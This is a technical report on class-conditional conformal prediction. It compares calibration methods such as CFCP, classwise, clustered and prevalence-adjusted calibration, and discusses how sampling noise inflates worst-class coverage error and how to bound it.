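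CFCP covered the largest share of classes in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was ImageNet-V2 with LAC, where it covered 44.6% of classes and standard calibration covered 45.2%. In the other 15, it led the best competitor by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, so several of these wins are narrow. Its sets were also smaller than the best competitor's in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

It did not have the lowest MaxCE in any comparison. It had the highest of all six methods in six comparisons and tied for the highest in a seventh. Classwise calibration had the lowest MaxCE, alone or tied, in eleven. The table shows the results with the APS score.

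| Dataset | Share of classes covered: CFCP, standard | Average set size: CFCP, standard | MaxCE: CFCP, standard | Lowest MaxCE of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 59.0%, 51.6% | 8.3, 11.1 | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.172 (neighbourhood) |
| ImageNet | 67.2%, 65.5% | 15.1, 35.2 | 0.380, 0.392 | 0.240 (classwise) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.4%, 71.0% | 31.2, 64.7 | 0.500, 0.520 | 0.440 (classwise) |
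| WOS-46985 | 63.3%, 54.6% | 1.5, 3.4 | 0.837, 0.300 | 0.240 (clustered) |

CFCP had a lower MaxCE than standard calibration alone in six comparisons, a higher one in eight and the same in two. Many of the differences are small, and some may be no larger than sampling noise.

On the abstracts, by contrast, CFCP with APS had a higher MaxCE than standard calibration (0.837 against 0.300), even though it covered more research areas and used sets less than half as large. Averaged over the five splits, coverage of the worst research area was about 6% with CFCP and 60% with standard calibration. The 95% intervals on both MaxCE figures were roughly ±0.11, so they are far from overlapping.

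The smaller sets could explain part of this gap, since the comparison does not hold set size fixed. They can't explain all of it, because with SAPS, CFCP returned larger sets than standard calibration on the same abstracts (2.3 labels against 1.3) and still had a higher MaxCE (0.827 against 0.420).

CFCP did not have the lowest prevalence-weighted under-coverage in any of the sixteen comparisons either. Lavi and colleagues write that CFCP is "not uniformly best" on this measure and on MaxCE, but it was best in none of the 32 comparisons across the two. They do show that CFCP's smaller sets leave some room to improve. On ImageNet-V2 with APS, raising CFCP's marginal coverage by one point reduced its weighted under-coverage from 0.046 to 0.041. The best competitor had 0.042, with sets about twice as large.

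The conflict extends beyond averages and the maximum. The share of classes covered does not change when a class's coverage rises from 6% to 80%, while the other two measures can improve. A method can therefore raise this share by moving many classes from just below the target to just above it, even if a few others get much worse.

MaxCE can be up to K times the average under-coverage, which is 1,000 times on ImageNet. In these results, it was roughly 8 to 18 times the average across all six methods and four scores, because many classes shared the shortfall. The ImageNet test set has equal numbers of photographs per class, so weighted and unweighted under-coverage are the same.

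### A problem with the clustered baseline

The figures for clustered calibration need some caution because a software fault may have affected them. Lavi and colleagues ran standard, classwise and clustered calibration with the TorchCP software library but do not state which version. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited thirteen conformal prediction packages in November 2026 and found a fault in the clustered method of TorchCP 1.2.1. A class with too little data to join a cluster should get the same threshold as in standard calibration, but the library put the label of every such class into every set.

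This fault keeps coverage valid but makes the sets much too large. In a test with 100 classes, 30 of them rare, the average set held 34.3 labels, compared with 6.0 for standard calibration. The fault would also lower MaxCE artificially, because a label in every set has perfect coverage. The effect would probably be greatest on the abstracts, where class sizes differ most and where clustered calibration had the lowest MaxCE with APS and RAPS.

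The main findings do not depend on the clustered calibration results. Manokhin found the library's standard and classwise methods correct, and even without clustered calibration, CFCP would not have the lowest MaxCE in any comparison. On the share of classes covered, clustered calibration was the strongest competitor in only one of the sixteen comparisons. Manokhin's paper presents a rival package, so its author has an interest in finding faults, but it comes with scripts that reproduce them. The audit applies only to the library version it names, and the earlier experiments may have used a different one.

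### Why the authors treat MaxCE as secondary

Lavi and colleagues expected CFCP to do poorly on MaxCE. It averages over nearby clusters, so neighbouring classes can outweigh a rare or unusual one. It also uses a single threshold, so it cannot correct this for one class without loosening the prediction sets for all classes. They therefore use the share of classes covered and set size as their main measures, and MaxCE and weighted under-coverage to show the remaining failures. They note that the share of classes covered is a natural yes-or-no version of the requirement that every class reach the target, and that earlier papers use similar counts.

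This fairly describes the method's purpose, and the paper deserves credit for reporting results that count against the method. But it is a weaker reason for others to rank methods this way. The chosen measure is the one on which CFCP beats the other methods, and a library using CFCP to sort abstracts would presumably want to know that the prediction sets almost never included one research area.

Their case study on CIFAR-100 shows that a badly served class need not be rare. They took the classes that CFCP covered worst and compared their coverage under CFCP and neighbourhood calibration. With APS, coverage was 74.4% under CFCP and 81.6% under neighbourhood calibration for turtles, 78.4% and 86.4% for possums, and 80.8% and 90.4% for elephants. Turtles were also the worst class with RAPS, at 73.6%. Every class makes up exactly 1% of the dataset, so rarity can't explain the low coverage. They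 attribute it to classes that look alike in the network's representation, or to the averaging and the shared threshold.

The classifier was unsure about turtles, and APS gave them larger sets, averaging 12.9 labels compared with 8.3 overall. These sets were still too small to reach 90% coverage. Neighbourhood calibration averaged 19.6 labels for the same photographs and also fell short of 90%.

Turtles, the worst class in the case study, fell 15.6 points short of the target, but the table gives a MaxCE of 22 points for CFCP with APS on CIFAR-100. The figures differ because the case study averages each class's coverage over the five splits and then takes the lowest, while MaxCE takes the lowest class in each split and then averages. Each split has only about 25 test photographs per class, so a different class can have the lowest coverage each time, partly by chance.

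## How sampling noise inflates the worst-class figure

A class can score worst in a test because its prediction sets are bad or because its few test cases happened to be difficult. MaxCE does not distinguish between these causes. With many classes and few test cases in each, chance alone can produce a large MaxCE.

### Why the maximum is too high on average

Suppose 100 classes all have a true coverage of exactly 90%, matching the target, so the true MaxCE is zero. If a test uses 25 cases of each class, a class has 2.5 misses on average and a 3.3% chance of six or more. Among 100 classes, about three on average will have at least six misses. Their measured coverage is 76% or less, so the measured MaxCE is 0.14 or higher.

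*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof that sampling noise biases any minimum of measured coverage rates downward. The lowest measured coverage can never be higher than the measured coverage of the truly worst class, so its average over many repeated tests can't be higher than that class's true coverage. Unless the same class comes last every time, the measured minimum is too low on average, which makes MaxCE too high. Each class's own estimate is unbiased, and the bias comes from picking out the lowest one after the test.

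The same paper shows how large the effect can be for worst-slab coverage, which searches over slices of the input data instead of classes. In a simulation with eight input features, prediction sets built from the true distribution had 90% coverage for every input, but their measured worst-slab coverage on 1,500 test points was 79%. For a second method, whose coverage did vary with the input, it was 74%, so the measure barely distinguished the two methods. Even with 50,000 test points, it still underestimated worst-case coverage.

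Measures of unfairness between groups of people have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the gap between the best and worst group and the largest deviation from the average. In one simulation they divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups with known true rates. All six measures overstated the differences between groups. The error grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people.

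This can mislead anyone who compares two ways of dividing the same population. If a system is tested across 15 age groups and 40 languages, the differences between languages will tend to look larger even if the true differences are the same size. Lum and colleagues also trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Based on the usual intervals, the share of high earners the model identified appeared to differ by race and by age. After a correction for sampling noise, the intervals for these differences included zero, so the data could not establish whether the model served every group equally well.

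### Calculating the noise floor

The noise floor is the MaxCE that a test would show on average if every class were covered exactly at the target. Suppose there are K classes with n test cases each. The number of misses in a class then follows a binomial distribution with n trials and a miss probability of α. Let F(m) be the probability of at most m misses in one class. If the classes are independent, the probability that no class has more than m misses is F(m) raised to the power K. The expected largest number of misses is the sum of 1 − F(m)ᴷ over all m from 0 to n − 1, so

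noise floor = (1/n) × Σₘ [1 − F(m)ᴷ] − α.

For 100 classes with 25 cases each and a 90% target, the probability F(k) that a given class has at most k misses is 0.967 for k = 5, 0.991 for k = 6 and 0.998 for k = 7. The probabilities that all 100 classes stay within these limits are the hundredth powers, 0.03, 0.39 and 0.80. The largest number of misses is therefore usually six or seven, and its expected value is 6.84. Dividing by 25 gives an expected worst-class miss rate of 27.3%, which is 17 points above the 10% the target allows.

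The table gives the floor for three of the datasets Lavi and colleagues used, next to the lowest and highest MaxCE they reported across all methods and scores. The floors are this report's own calculations. They assume independent classes and leave out noise in the calibration data, which changes the true coverages.

| Dataset | Classes | Test cases per class | Expected largest number of misses | Noise floor | Reported MaxCE |
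|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 25 | 6.84 | 0.17 | 0.16–0.25 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 12.94 | 0.16 | 0.24–0.56 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | 10 | 4.95 | 0.40 | 0.44–0.90 |

A rough formula for the floor is √(2α(1 − α) ln K / n). It gives 0.18, 0.16 and 0.35 for the three datasets, so it works well except when n is very small. The number of test cases per class matters much more than the number of classes. Quadrupling the cases per class halves the floor, while going from 100 to 1,000 classes raises it by only about a fifth. With 1,000 classes, lowering the floor to 0.05 takes roughly 500 cases per class.

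Subtracting the floor from a measured MaxCE does not give the true value. In the CIFAR-100 set-up, suppose that one class has a true coverage of 60% while the other 99 are at 90%. That class nearly always has the lowest measured coverage, so the expected MaxCE is 0.305, very close to the true 0.30. If the bad class instead has a true coverage of 80%, the true MaxCE is 0.10, but the expected measurement is 0.18, compared with 0.17 if there were no bad class. A test of this size can therefore detect a severe failure but can barely distinguish a moderate one from no failure.

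### Which reported differences could be noise

On CIFAR-100, sampling noise could explain most of the differences in maximum coverage error (MaxCE). Each reported figure is an average over five random splits. If every class had exactly the target coverage, the average would usually lie between about 0.13 and 0.22, allowing for the overlap between the test samples. Of the 24 results, 21 are at or below 0.22, and the three above it all belong to standard calibration. With the APS score, CFCP had a MaxCE of 0.220 and standard calibration had 0.212, a difference equivalent to one photograph in one of the five splits.

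The methods may still differ in quality. Because they were tested on the same photographs, they share some of the noise, and that part cancels out when they are compared. A proper test would compare them photograph by photograph, which can't be done from the published averages.

On ImageNet, every method's MaxCE is well above what sampling noise alone would usually produce. If every class had a true coverage of 90%, the chance of a MaxCE of 0.24 or more would be about 0.4%, and 0.24 is the lowest value any method achieved. So every method probably leaves at least one class short of the target. Small differences between methods are still unreliable, because with 50 test photographs per class, the measured coverage of a class near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. With APS, CFCP (0.380) and standard calibration (0.392) differ by only 0.012, while a single photograph changes a class's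 measured coverage by 0.02.

The published intervals can make the results look more precise than they are. Lavi and colleagues report CFCP's MaxCE on ImageNet with APS as 0.380 ± 0.000. They recalibrated the system five times but tested it on the same 50,000 photographs each time. The interval therefore includes variation from the calibration data but not the noise from having only 50 test photographs per class.

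ImageNet-V2 is the hardest case to interpret because it has only ten photographs per class, so one more miss in the worst class raises MaxCE by 0.10. The three lowest values with APS were 0.44, 0.46 and 0.50, which noise alone could produce. With the other three scores, every method had a MaxCE of at least 0.68. If all classes were at the target, a value of 0.70 or more would occur less than once in a thousand tests, so noise alone does not explain these shortfalls.

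With only ten test photographs of a class, the measured MaxCE can overstate the true one. CFCP had a MaxCE of 0.90 with LAC, so its sets missed all ten photographs of some class, but that class's true coverage may still be above zero. If twenty classes each had a true coverage of 25%, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them had ten misses out of ten. The test would then show a MaxCE of 0.90 when the true value was 0.65.

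The research areas in the scientific abstracts differ in size, so no single floor applies to them. If the roughly 4,900 test abstracts were spread evenly over the 134 areas, the floor would be about 0.15. The real floor is probably higher, since two misses in an area with four test abstracts produce a 40-point shortfall. Small classes alone can't explain CFCP's much higher MaxCE with APS, because standard calibration was tested on the same abstracts. But the size of the gap may depend on a small number of abstracts.

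### Why the order of averaging matters

With APS on CIFAR-100, CFCP's shortfall for turtles (0.156) was smaller than its MaxCE (0.220) because the two figures were averaged in a different order. Averaging each class's coverage over the splits and then finding the worst class never gives a larger figure than finding the worst shortfall in each split and then averaging those shortfalls.

Suppose there are two classes, two splits and a coverage target of 90%. Class A has 80% coverage in the first split and 96% in the second, and class B has the reverse. The worst class is 10 points short in each split, so the average MaxCE is 0.10. But each class averages 88% over the two splits, so calculating MaxCE from the averaged coverages gives 0.02.

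With RAPS, CFCP's figure on CIFAR-100 was 0.164 when averaging came first and 0.212 when it came last. If one paper reported 0.164 and another reported 0.212, a reader comparing them would mistake the difference for an improvement.

Averaging over the five test samples first reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. All five came from the same 100 photographs per class, so together they give only as much information as about 62 independent photographs per class. Averaging lowers the floor from 0.17 to about 0.11. If every class were at the target, a shortfall as large as 0.156 would occur in some class less than one time in ten, so turtles probably are badly covered.

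Averaging before taking the maximum can also hide real failures. A hospital calibrates its software once. If each calibration leaves a different diagnosis badly covered, the averages over many calibrations may look fine for every diagnosis, even though each hospital's system fails some of its patients. Averaging the maxima reflects these failures but adds more noise. Researchers should state which order they used, and preferably report both results.

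### Comparing the result with simulated noise

Sharma and Dutta account for the bias by simulating the lowest class coverage of a valid system. For each class, they draw a random number of covered cases from a binomial distribution, using the class's actual number of test cases and a coverage probability of 90%. They record the lowest coverage over all classes, repeat the simulation 10,000 times and take the 2.5th percentile of the results. If the real system's lowest class coverage is below this value, sampling noise is unlikely to explain it.

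With 1,000 classes and 50 test images per class, the limit is about 70% coverage, or a MaxCE of 0.20, which matches the binomial formula above. With 200 classes and 150 images per class, the limit is about 79%. For one set of 196 car models, the limit was 56% in one experiment and 69% in another, only because the number of test photographs differed.

This procedure takes little computation and handles classes of unequal size, so there is little reason to report a MaxCE without it. However, it has low power to detect moderate failures. With 50 test images, a class with a true coverage of 75% will have measured coverage at or above the 70% limit about 84% of the time. A result inside the band therefore does not show that every class is well covered.

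Sharma and Dutta also report the share of classes below the limit to show how widespread the failure is. They warn that this share is not an error probability for individual classes. The 2.5% is the probability that the worst class falls below the limit, so a single class chosen in advance would almost never do so by chance.

Another approach is to choose the worst class on one half of the test data and measure its coverage on the other half. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes this for worst-slab coverage. The second half played no part in the choice, so the estimate for the chosen class is unbiased. But the chosen class may not be the worst one, in which case the estimate tends to understate the true MaxCE. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* mainly uses the biased version in its experiments because it shows possible failures more readily. That is reasonable for finding classes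 to investigate, but less so for reporting how bad the worst one is.

### Less extreme summaries and larger samples

Summaries that depend on more classes are less noisy than a maximum. Sharma and Dutta put more weight on the 5th and 10th percentiles of class coverage than on the minimum, and worst-tenth coverage works similarly. These summaries are still biased, because they also select classes after the test. If 1,000 classes all had a true coverage of 90% and 50 test cases each, worst-tenth coverage would be about 82%, a bias of 8 points, which is about half that of the maximum.

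Sampling noise also distorts the count of classes that reach the target. With 25 test cases, a class reaches 90% only if it has at most two misses, which happens just 54% of the time when its true coverage is exactly 90%. On CIFAR-100, the share of classes covered ranged from 52% to 60% across all methods and scores. A system with a true coverage of exactly 90% in every class would have scored about 54%, near the bottom of that range.

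A minimum class size removes the noisiest estimates. Sharma and Dutta's minimum of five cases is too low to remove much of the noise, because among classes with five test cases and a true coverage of 90%, 8% would have a measured coverage of 60% or less. A higher minimum excludes rare classes, as with the plant photographs. In iNaturalist, a minimum of ten would leave only about a tenth of the 8,142 species. Lum and colleagues make the same objection to dropping small groups of people from an audit, which can further marginalise already marginalised people.

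Collecting more test cases for the rare classes is better. For their study of plants and animals, Ding and colleagues made smaller versions of their datasets in which every species has 100 test photographs. They weighted each species by its frequency in the training data to recover marginal coverage. The full and smaller datasets gave similar results for averages such as macro-coverage, but the researchers needed the smaller ones to report on individual species.

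The maximum is unreliable even on the reduced datasets, which leave out species with too few photographs. With 1,000 classes and 100 test cases each, the noise floor is still 0.11. The reduced datasets also can't be used to measure how the system treats the rarest species.

### Confidence bounds for the worst class

The safest way to report MaxCE is with bounds that hold for every class at once. Ordinary 95% intervals don't do this, because with 100 classes about five of them will be wrong. A simple solution combines two standard results. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a class's measured coverage exceeds its true coverage by ε or more to exp(−2nε²). The union bound says that the probability of this happening in at least one class is no more than the sum over the K classes. To keep the total below δ, each class needs

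n ≥ ln(K/δ) / (2ε²)

test cases. For 100 classes, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is ln(2,000)/0.005, or about 1,520 cases per class and 152,000 in total. A guarantee in both directions takes about 1,660 per class.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for the most variable case, a coverage of 50%. With exact binomial bounds, only a little over 500 cases are needed to rule out a true coverage below 85% for a class measured at 90%. That is still twenty times the number of cases each class had in the CIFAR-100 tests.

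Wide bounds can still show that a failure is real. With 1,000 classes and 50 test cases each, the two-sided Hoeffding margin is 33 points. On ImageNet with LAC, the worst class under CFCP had measured coverage of 38%, so its true coverage could be as high as 71%. Even then, MaxCE would be at least 0.19.

The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test data, is a common alternative, but it fails if researchers simply recalculate the disparity on each new sample, because resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy. Lum and colleagues tested this for the variance between groups. When the groups truly differed, only 10% to 15% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. Correcting for both sources of noise raised this to 93% or more, but the correction depends on an exact formula for the bias of the variance, and no such formula is available for a maximum.

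In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use the bootstrap to estimate how large the biggest error in the measured rates might be across all groups, and set a bound for each group accordingly. In one example, they audited prediction sets with a 90% target over 1,275 overlapping intervals of a single input variable. They found with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

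The guarantee is exact only in large samples, and the bounds become very loose for small groups. The method improves on the union bound partly because overlapping groups tend to have similar errors. Classes do not overlap, so the improvement would probably be smaller for them.

Cherian and Candès offer a weaker guarantee for audits that only need to find problem groups. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, for instance to 10%. For a system with a thousand classes, this may be more practical than a bound on the single worst one, because developers get a list of classes to examine.

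## Calibration methods that protect the worst class, and what they cost

Developers can raise coverage for a poorly covered class by loosening thresholds, but this adds labels to the prediction sets. Standard calibration uses a single threshold, so loosening it also adds unnecessary labels from classes that already reach the target. Most alternatives give each class, or each group of similar classes, its own threshold. Others keep a shared threshold and change the score so that rare classes are more likely to be included.

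### One threshold per class

Classwise calibration runs the standard procedure once for each class.

1. Sort the calibration examples by their true label.
2. For a class with n examples, take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as that class's threshold. If this rank is higher than n, the threshold is infinite.
3. For a new input, score every candidate label and include each one whose score is at or below the threshold of its own class.

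At a 90% target, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples has no finite threshold, so every set includes its label. The minimum is 1/α − 1 examples, which means 19 for a 95% target and 99 for 99%. With nine to eighteen examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest score in the class, so one odd photograph can still add the label to a large share of all sets.

As with marginal coverage, the 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. Suppose a class has ten calibration examples, so that its threshold is the largest of ten scores. Its true coverage is below 80% if all ten scores come from the lowest 80% of the class's score distribution, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The coverage follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution, whose mean is 10/11, or about 91%, so the guarantee holds even though roughly one such class in nine has less than 80% coverage.

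The table shows how this risk adds up over 1,000 classes with equal numbers of calibration examples. The last column is the median over possible calibration sets, calculated from the Beta distributions.

| Calibration examples per class | Chance that a given class is below 80% | Expected number of classes below 80% | Typical true MaxCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 107 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 6.9% | 69 | 0.29 |
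| 50 | 1.9% | 19 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.12 |

With ten examples per class, then, the worst class typically has a true coverage of only about 48%.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about variation between calibration sets. In its experiments on classifying the movements of ships and robot arms, classwise calibration reduced under-coverage that a pooled threshold can hide.

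Extra information about a new case can make prediction sets smaller without weakening the classwise guarantee. People who use plant-identification apps often upload several photographs of one plant, and Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025), in *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, show how to combine them. A simple rule builds a classwise set for each photograph and keeps the species that appear in at least half of the sets. To guarantee 90% coverage, this rule needs a 95% target for each set. Fermanian and colleagues work out the exact distribution of the number of sets that contain the true species, which lets them replace "at least half" with a sharper cut-off and get smaller sets with the same guarantee. Their argument assumes that the new photographs are exchangeable with the calibration photographs of that species, which may not hold if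 one person takes all the new photographs of the same plant in the same light.

### Pooling classes with similar scores

Clustered calibration, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets classes share calibration data if their scores behave alike.

1. Split the calibration data into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarise the scores of each class by a few quantiles, such as the median and the 90% point.
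3. Group classes with similar quantiles using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Set aside the classes that have too few examples for a reliable summary.
4. In the second part, pool the scores within each cluster and compute one threshold per cluster. The classes set aside get the threshold of standard calibration.

The default settings aim for at least 150 examples per cluster, so the thresholds are much more stable than those of small single classes. However, the guarantee of at least 90% coverage holds on average over each cluster, not for each class in it.

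The coverage guarantee for a single class depends on how similar the scores are across the classes in its cluster. Suppose that, for any threshold, the share of scores at or below it differs by at most ε between any two classes in the same cluster. The cluster's coverage is an average of the coverages of its classes, so no class can be more than ε below it. Each class therefore has a coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. With a 90% target and an ε of 0.05, for example, the guarantee is 85%.

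However, ε is unknown and hard to estimate from small samples. Even if two classes have identical score distributions, samples of twenty scores from each will typically differ by about 0.25 at some threshold. The bound explains why pooling similar classes works, but it does not give a developer a usable limit on MaxCE. It also excludes the classes set aside for lack of data.

The ImageNet results show how much pooling shrinks the prediction sets. They use the LAC score and a 90% coverage target, and each cell gives CovGap in percentage points followed by the average set size.

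| Average calibration examples per class | Standard | Classwise | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2, 1.9 labels | 7.7, 354.4 labels | 4.9, 2.5 labels |
| 20 | 5.2, 1.9 labels | 5.4, 23.0 labels | 3.9, 2.7 labels |
| 50 | 5.3, 1.9 labels | 3.4, 5.1 labels | 3.1, 2.6 labels |
| 75 | 5.2, 1.9 labels | 2.8, 4.2 labels | 2.8, 2.7 labels |

Standard calibration does not improve with more data, because its error comes from using one threshold for all classes, not from noise. Classwise calibration improves a lot with more data, but with little data its prediction sets contain a third of all labels. Clustering clearly improves results from twenty examples per class onward and adds less than one label to the average set.

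Changing the score can also make coverage more even across classes. With APS, standard calibration had a CovGap of 2.6 points, but its sets held about 26 labels. Clustering with 75 examples per class reduced the gap only to 2.2 points. Changing the score therefore evened out coverage about as much as changing the calibration method, but with sets roughly ten times as large.

Ding and colleagues recommend standard calibration when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, clustering when classes average 20 to 75 examples, and classwise calibration when even the rarest class has at least about 100. They base this advice on CovGap, but methods with the same CovGap can differ in MaxCE. A class with unusual scores has to share a threshold when it joins a cluster, so its coverage can drop even if the average gap improves.

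### Limiting how far down the ranking a label can be

Classwise calibration can exclude a label that the classifier ranks first on one input and include the same label when it ranks fifth on another. *Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration*, the 2024 paper that introduced RC3P, gives an example with the APS score. Suppose the threshold for a class is 0.85. When the classifier ranks the label first with a probability of 0.9, the label's score is also 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the label is excluded. On another input, the label ranks fifth but is included because its score is only 0.8.

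RC3P adds a limit on the rank.

1. For each class, find how often the true label falls outside the classifier's top k choices, for every value of k.
2. Choose the smallest k for which this happens in less than a share α of cases.
3. Subtract that share from α. The remainder is how many of the class's cases the score threshold may miss.
4. Include the label for a new input only if it ranks in the top k and its score is at or below the class threshold.

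Suppose that 12% of haemorrhages fall outside the classifier's top two diagnoses and 7% fall outside its top three. A 90% target allows 10% misses in total, so k is 3 and the score threshold may miss another 3%. The software then lists haemorrhage only when it is among the three most likely diagnoses. A threshold that misses only 3% needs at least 33 calibration examples to be finite, compared with nine for classwise calibration. But an infinite threshold is less harmful here, because the rank limit still keeps haemorrhage out of many sets.

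RC3P provably guarantees the target coverage in every class for any classifier. In tests on four datasets, its sets were 26% smaller on average than those of earlier methods for class coverage, or 35% smaller excluding CIFAR-10, the easiest dataset.

The proof behind these results treats each class's top-k error as known, but developers have to estimate it, often from a handful of examples. In their later plant study, Ding and colleagues point out that estimating this error from the calibration data breaks the exchangeability assumption, and that this explains why RC3P's marginal coverage was sometimes below the target.

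In *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, Liu, Huang and Ong (2026) tested RC3P on a version of ImageNet they made so that the most common class had 25 times as many examples as the rarest. With a 95% coverage target and the APS score, RC3P covered only 89.6% of all cases. Its CovGap was 15.3 points, compared with 9.6 for standard calibration.

### Scores and thresholds for rare classes

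Methods that need data from each class work poorly on long-tailed datasets, which have a few very common classes and many rare ones. In Pl@ntNet-300K, 105 of the 1,081 plant species had no calibration photographs. Clustering does not help these species, because it gives them the standard threshold. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues with a 95% target, no class had enough data to join a cluster, so the method was the same as standard calibration.

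The plant study proposes two methods to address this. The first, prevalence adjustment, changes the score and then applies standard calibration. It divides the classifier's probability for a label by how common that label is in the training data, and adds the labels with the highest ratios to the set first. Suppose a photograph has a 60% probability of showing a common plant that makes up 2% of the data, and a 1% probability of showing a rare one that makes up 0.01%. The ratios are 30 and 100, so the rare plant enters the set first.

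Listing the labels for which this ratio is highest maximizes macro-coverage for a given average set size, provided the probabilities are correct. Listing species y for photographs that look like x adds one label each time such a photograph arrives, so it increases average set size in proportion to p(x). It also increases the coverage of species y in proportion to how often that species' photographs look like x, written p(x | y). The coverage gained per added label is therefore proportional to p(x | y)/p(x), which by Bayes' rule equals p(y | x)/p(y), the ratio in the score.

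The second proposal keeps the LAC score and interpolates between two thresholds:

threshold for class y = τ × classwise threshold + (1 − τ) × standard threshold.

The developer chooses τ between 0 and 1. If the classwise threshold is infinite, the method replaces it with 1, the highest possible LAC score. Suppose the standard threshold is 0.70. A species without enough data has a classwise threshold of 1 and enters every set. With τ = 0.99, its threshold falls to 0.997, so it enters only if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.3%. Classifiers give rare species a much lower probability for most photographs, so moving slightly away from classwise calibration removes most of the unnecessary labels.

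An interpolated threshold is never lower than the lower of the two it combines. Each of those two thresholds misses at most a share α of all cases, so the interpolated one misses at most 2α, and the marginal guarantee for a 90% target is 80%. Marginal coverage in the plant data was between 90% and 91%. A more elaborate version, which also uses calibration examples from classes of similar frequency, restores the 90% guarantee but did no better in the tests.

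The table compares the methods on Pl@ntNet-300K with a 90% target.

| Method | Species with coverage of 50% or less | Average under-coverage | Macro-coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.9% (421 species) | 0.398 | 52.5% | 1.57 |
| Clustered | 39.8% | 0.406 | 51.3% | 1.57 |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.9 | 24.8% | 0.265 | 67.1% | 2.24 |
| Prevalence-adjusted | 16.7% (180 species) | 0.193 | 75.5% | 2.57 |
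| Interpolated, τ just below 1 | 9.8% | 0.109 | 85.6% | 7.58 |
| Classwise | 0% | 0.006 | 97.6% | 780 |

Prevalence adjustment more than halves the number of badly covered species and adds one label per photograph, which is a very good trade for someone identifying plants. It helped less on iNaturalist, where the share of species with coverage at or below 50% fell from 5.8% to 4.2% and sets grew from 10.9 to 11.3 labels. Classwise sets on iNaturalist held 7,430 of the 8,142 species.

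In the plant data, prevalence adjustment leaves 241 fewer species with coverage at or below 50% than standard calibration does, but MaxCE does not reflect this improvement. Both methods have a measured MaxCE of 0.90 because neither covered *Abeliophyllum distichum*, an endangered shrub with only four examples in the dataset. The shrub's true coverage may be higher, since there was so little test data. Classwise calibration covered it every time, but with sets of 784 species.

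### Giving some species more weight

A developer who knows which classes matter most can adjust the score to favor them. Ding and colleagues multiplied the prevalence-adjusted ratio by 10, 100 or 1,000 for 33 of the plant species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists as at risk. Higher multipliers raised the average coverage of these species and made the sets slightly larger, but did not visibly change the average coverage of the other species.

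The downside is small because weighting makes only 33 species easier to include in the prediction sets. Weighting is therefore practical when the important classes are few and known in advance. But the reported improvement is an average over the 33 species, and the method guarantees only marginal coverage, so one of them could still have very low coverage.

Liu and colleagues instead make it harder for common labels to enter the prediction set. Their score adds a penalty when the classifier ranks a common label low. Keeping marginal coverage at 90% then requires a looser shared threshold, which admits more rare labels.

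With the LAC score on the more unbalanced ImageNet version, this method reduced the coverage gap between common and rare classes from 7.5 points to 1.2, but sets grew from 15.4 to 17.9 labels. Calibrating the common and rare classes separately is much simpler and reduced the gap to 2.0 points with 17.2 labels, so the advantage over it is small.

A second version scales the penalty by how common each class is, to even out coverage between individual classes. With LAC, it lowered CovGap from 18.9 to 16.0 points, but sets grew from 15.3 to 37.6 labels. The paper calls the increase in set size modest, which fits the APS results (35.6 to 36.5 labels) but not the LAC results.

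The CovGap figures are also hard to interpret, because the dataset has only 2,453 test photographs for 1,000 classes. Even if every class had a true coverage of exactly 90%, CovGap would be about 16 points with two test photographs per class and about 15 with three. The test is therefore too small to show whether a drop to 16 points leaves little room for further improvement or partly reflects the larger sets.

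### A guarantee for the average over classes

Prevalence adjustment is designed for high macro-coverage but doesn't guarantee any particular level. The method of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, mentioned earlier as the first to guarantee a level, does so by weighting the calibration examples.

1. Give each of the K classes a weight of 1/K, and divide it equally among that class's calibration examples.
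2. If a class has no examples, put its weight on an infinite score.
3. Raise the target level by the largest weight that any single example carries.
4. Set the shared threshold at the lowest score for which the examples at or below it carry at least this much weight in total.

The correction in the third step is usually tiny. If there are 330 species and the rarest has five calibration examples, the largest weight is 1/(330 × 5), or about 0.0006, so the target rises from 90% to 90.06%. Classwise calibration needs a separate correction for every class, which makes its sets much larger.

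Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the method on reduced datasets, with a macro-coverage goal of 95%. On 330 plant species, it produced 9.2 labels per set with LAC and 4.4 with the prevalence-adjusted score, while classwise calibration produced 263. On 857 species from iNaturalist, the figures were 30.2, 19.6 and 827. Classwise calibration gives a stronger guarantee in return for its larger sets, but in the iNaturalist test those sets contained almost every species.

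The full plant dataset would be much harder because 105 species, 9.7% of the total, have no calibration photographs, and their weight is assigned to an infinite score. A 90% target allows only 10% of the weight to lie above the threshold, so the threshold would have to be high enough to cover more than 99% of the weight of all other species. Developers can avoid this by reducing the weights of such species after seeing the counts, but the guarantee then no longer protects them.

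As shown earlier, macro-coverage can stay high when one class fails completely. If coverage for one of 330 species falls from 90% to zero, macro-coverage falls by only 0.27 percentage points. Optimising macro-coverage can even lower the coverage of a hard class. If a species looks like many others, the ratio p(x | y)/p(x) is low for most of its photographs, so the optimal sets leave it out and list species that are easier to cover.

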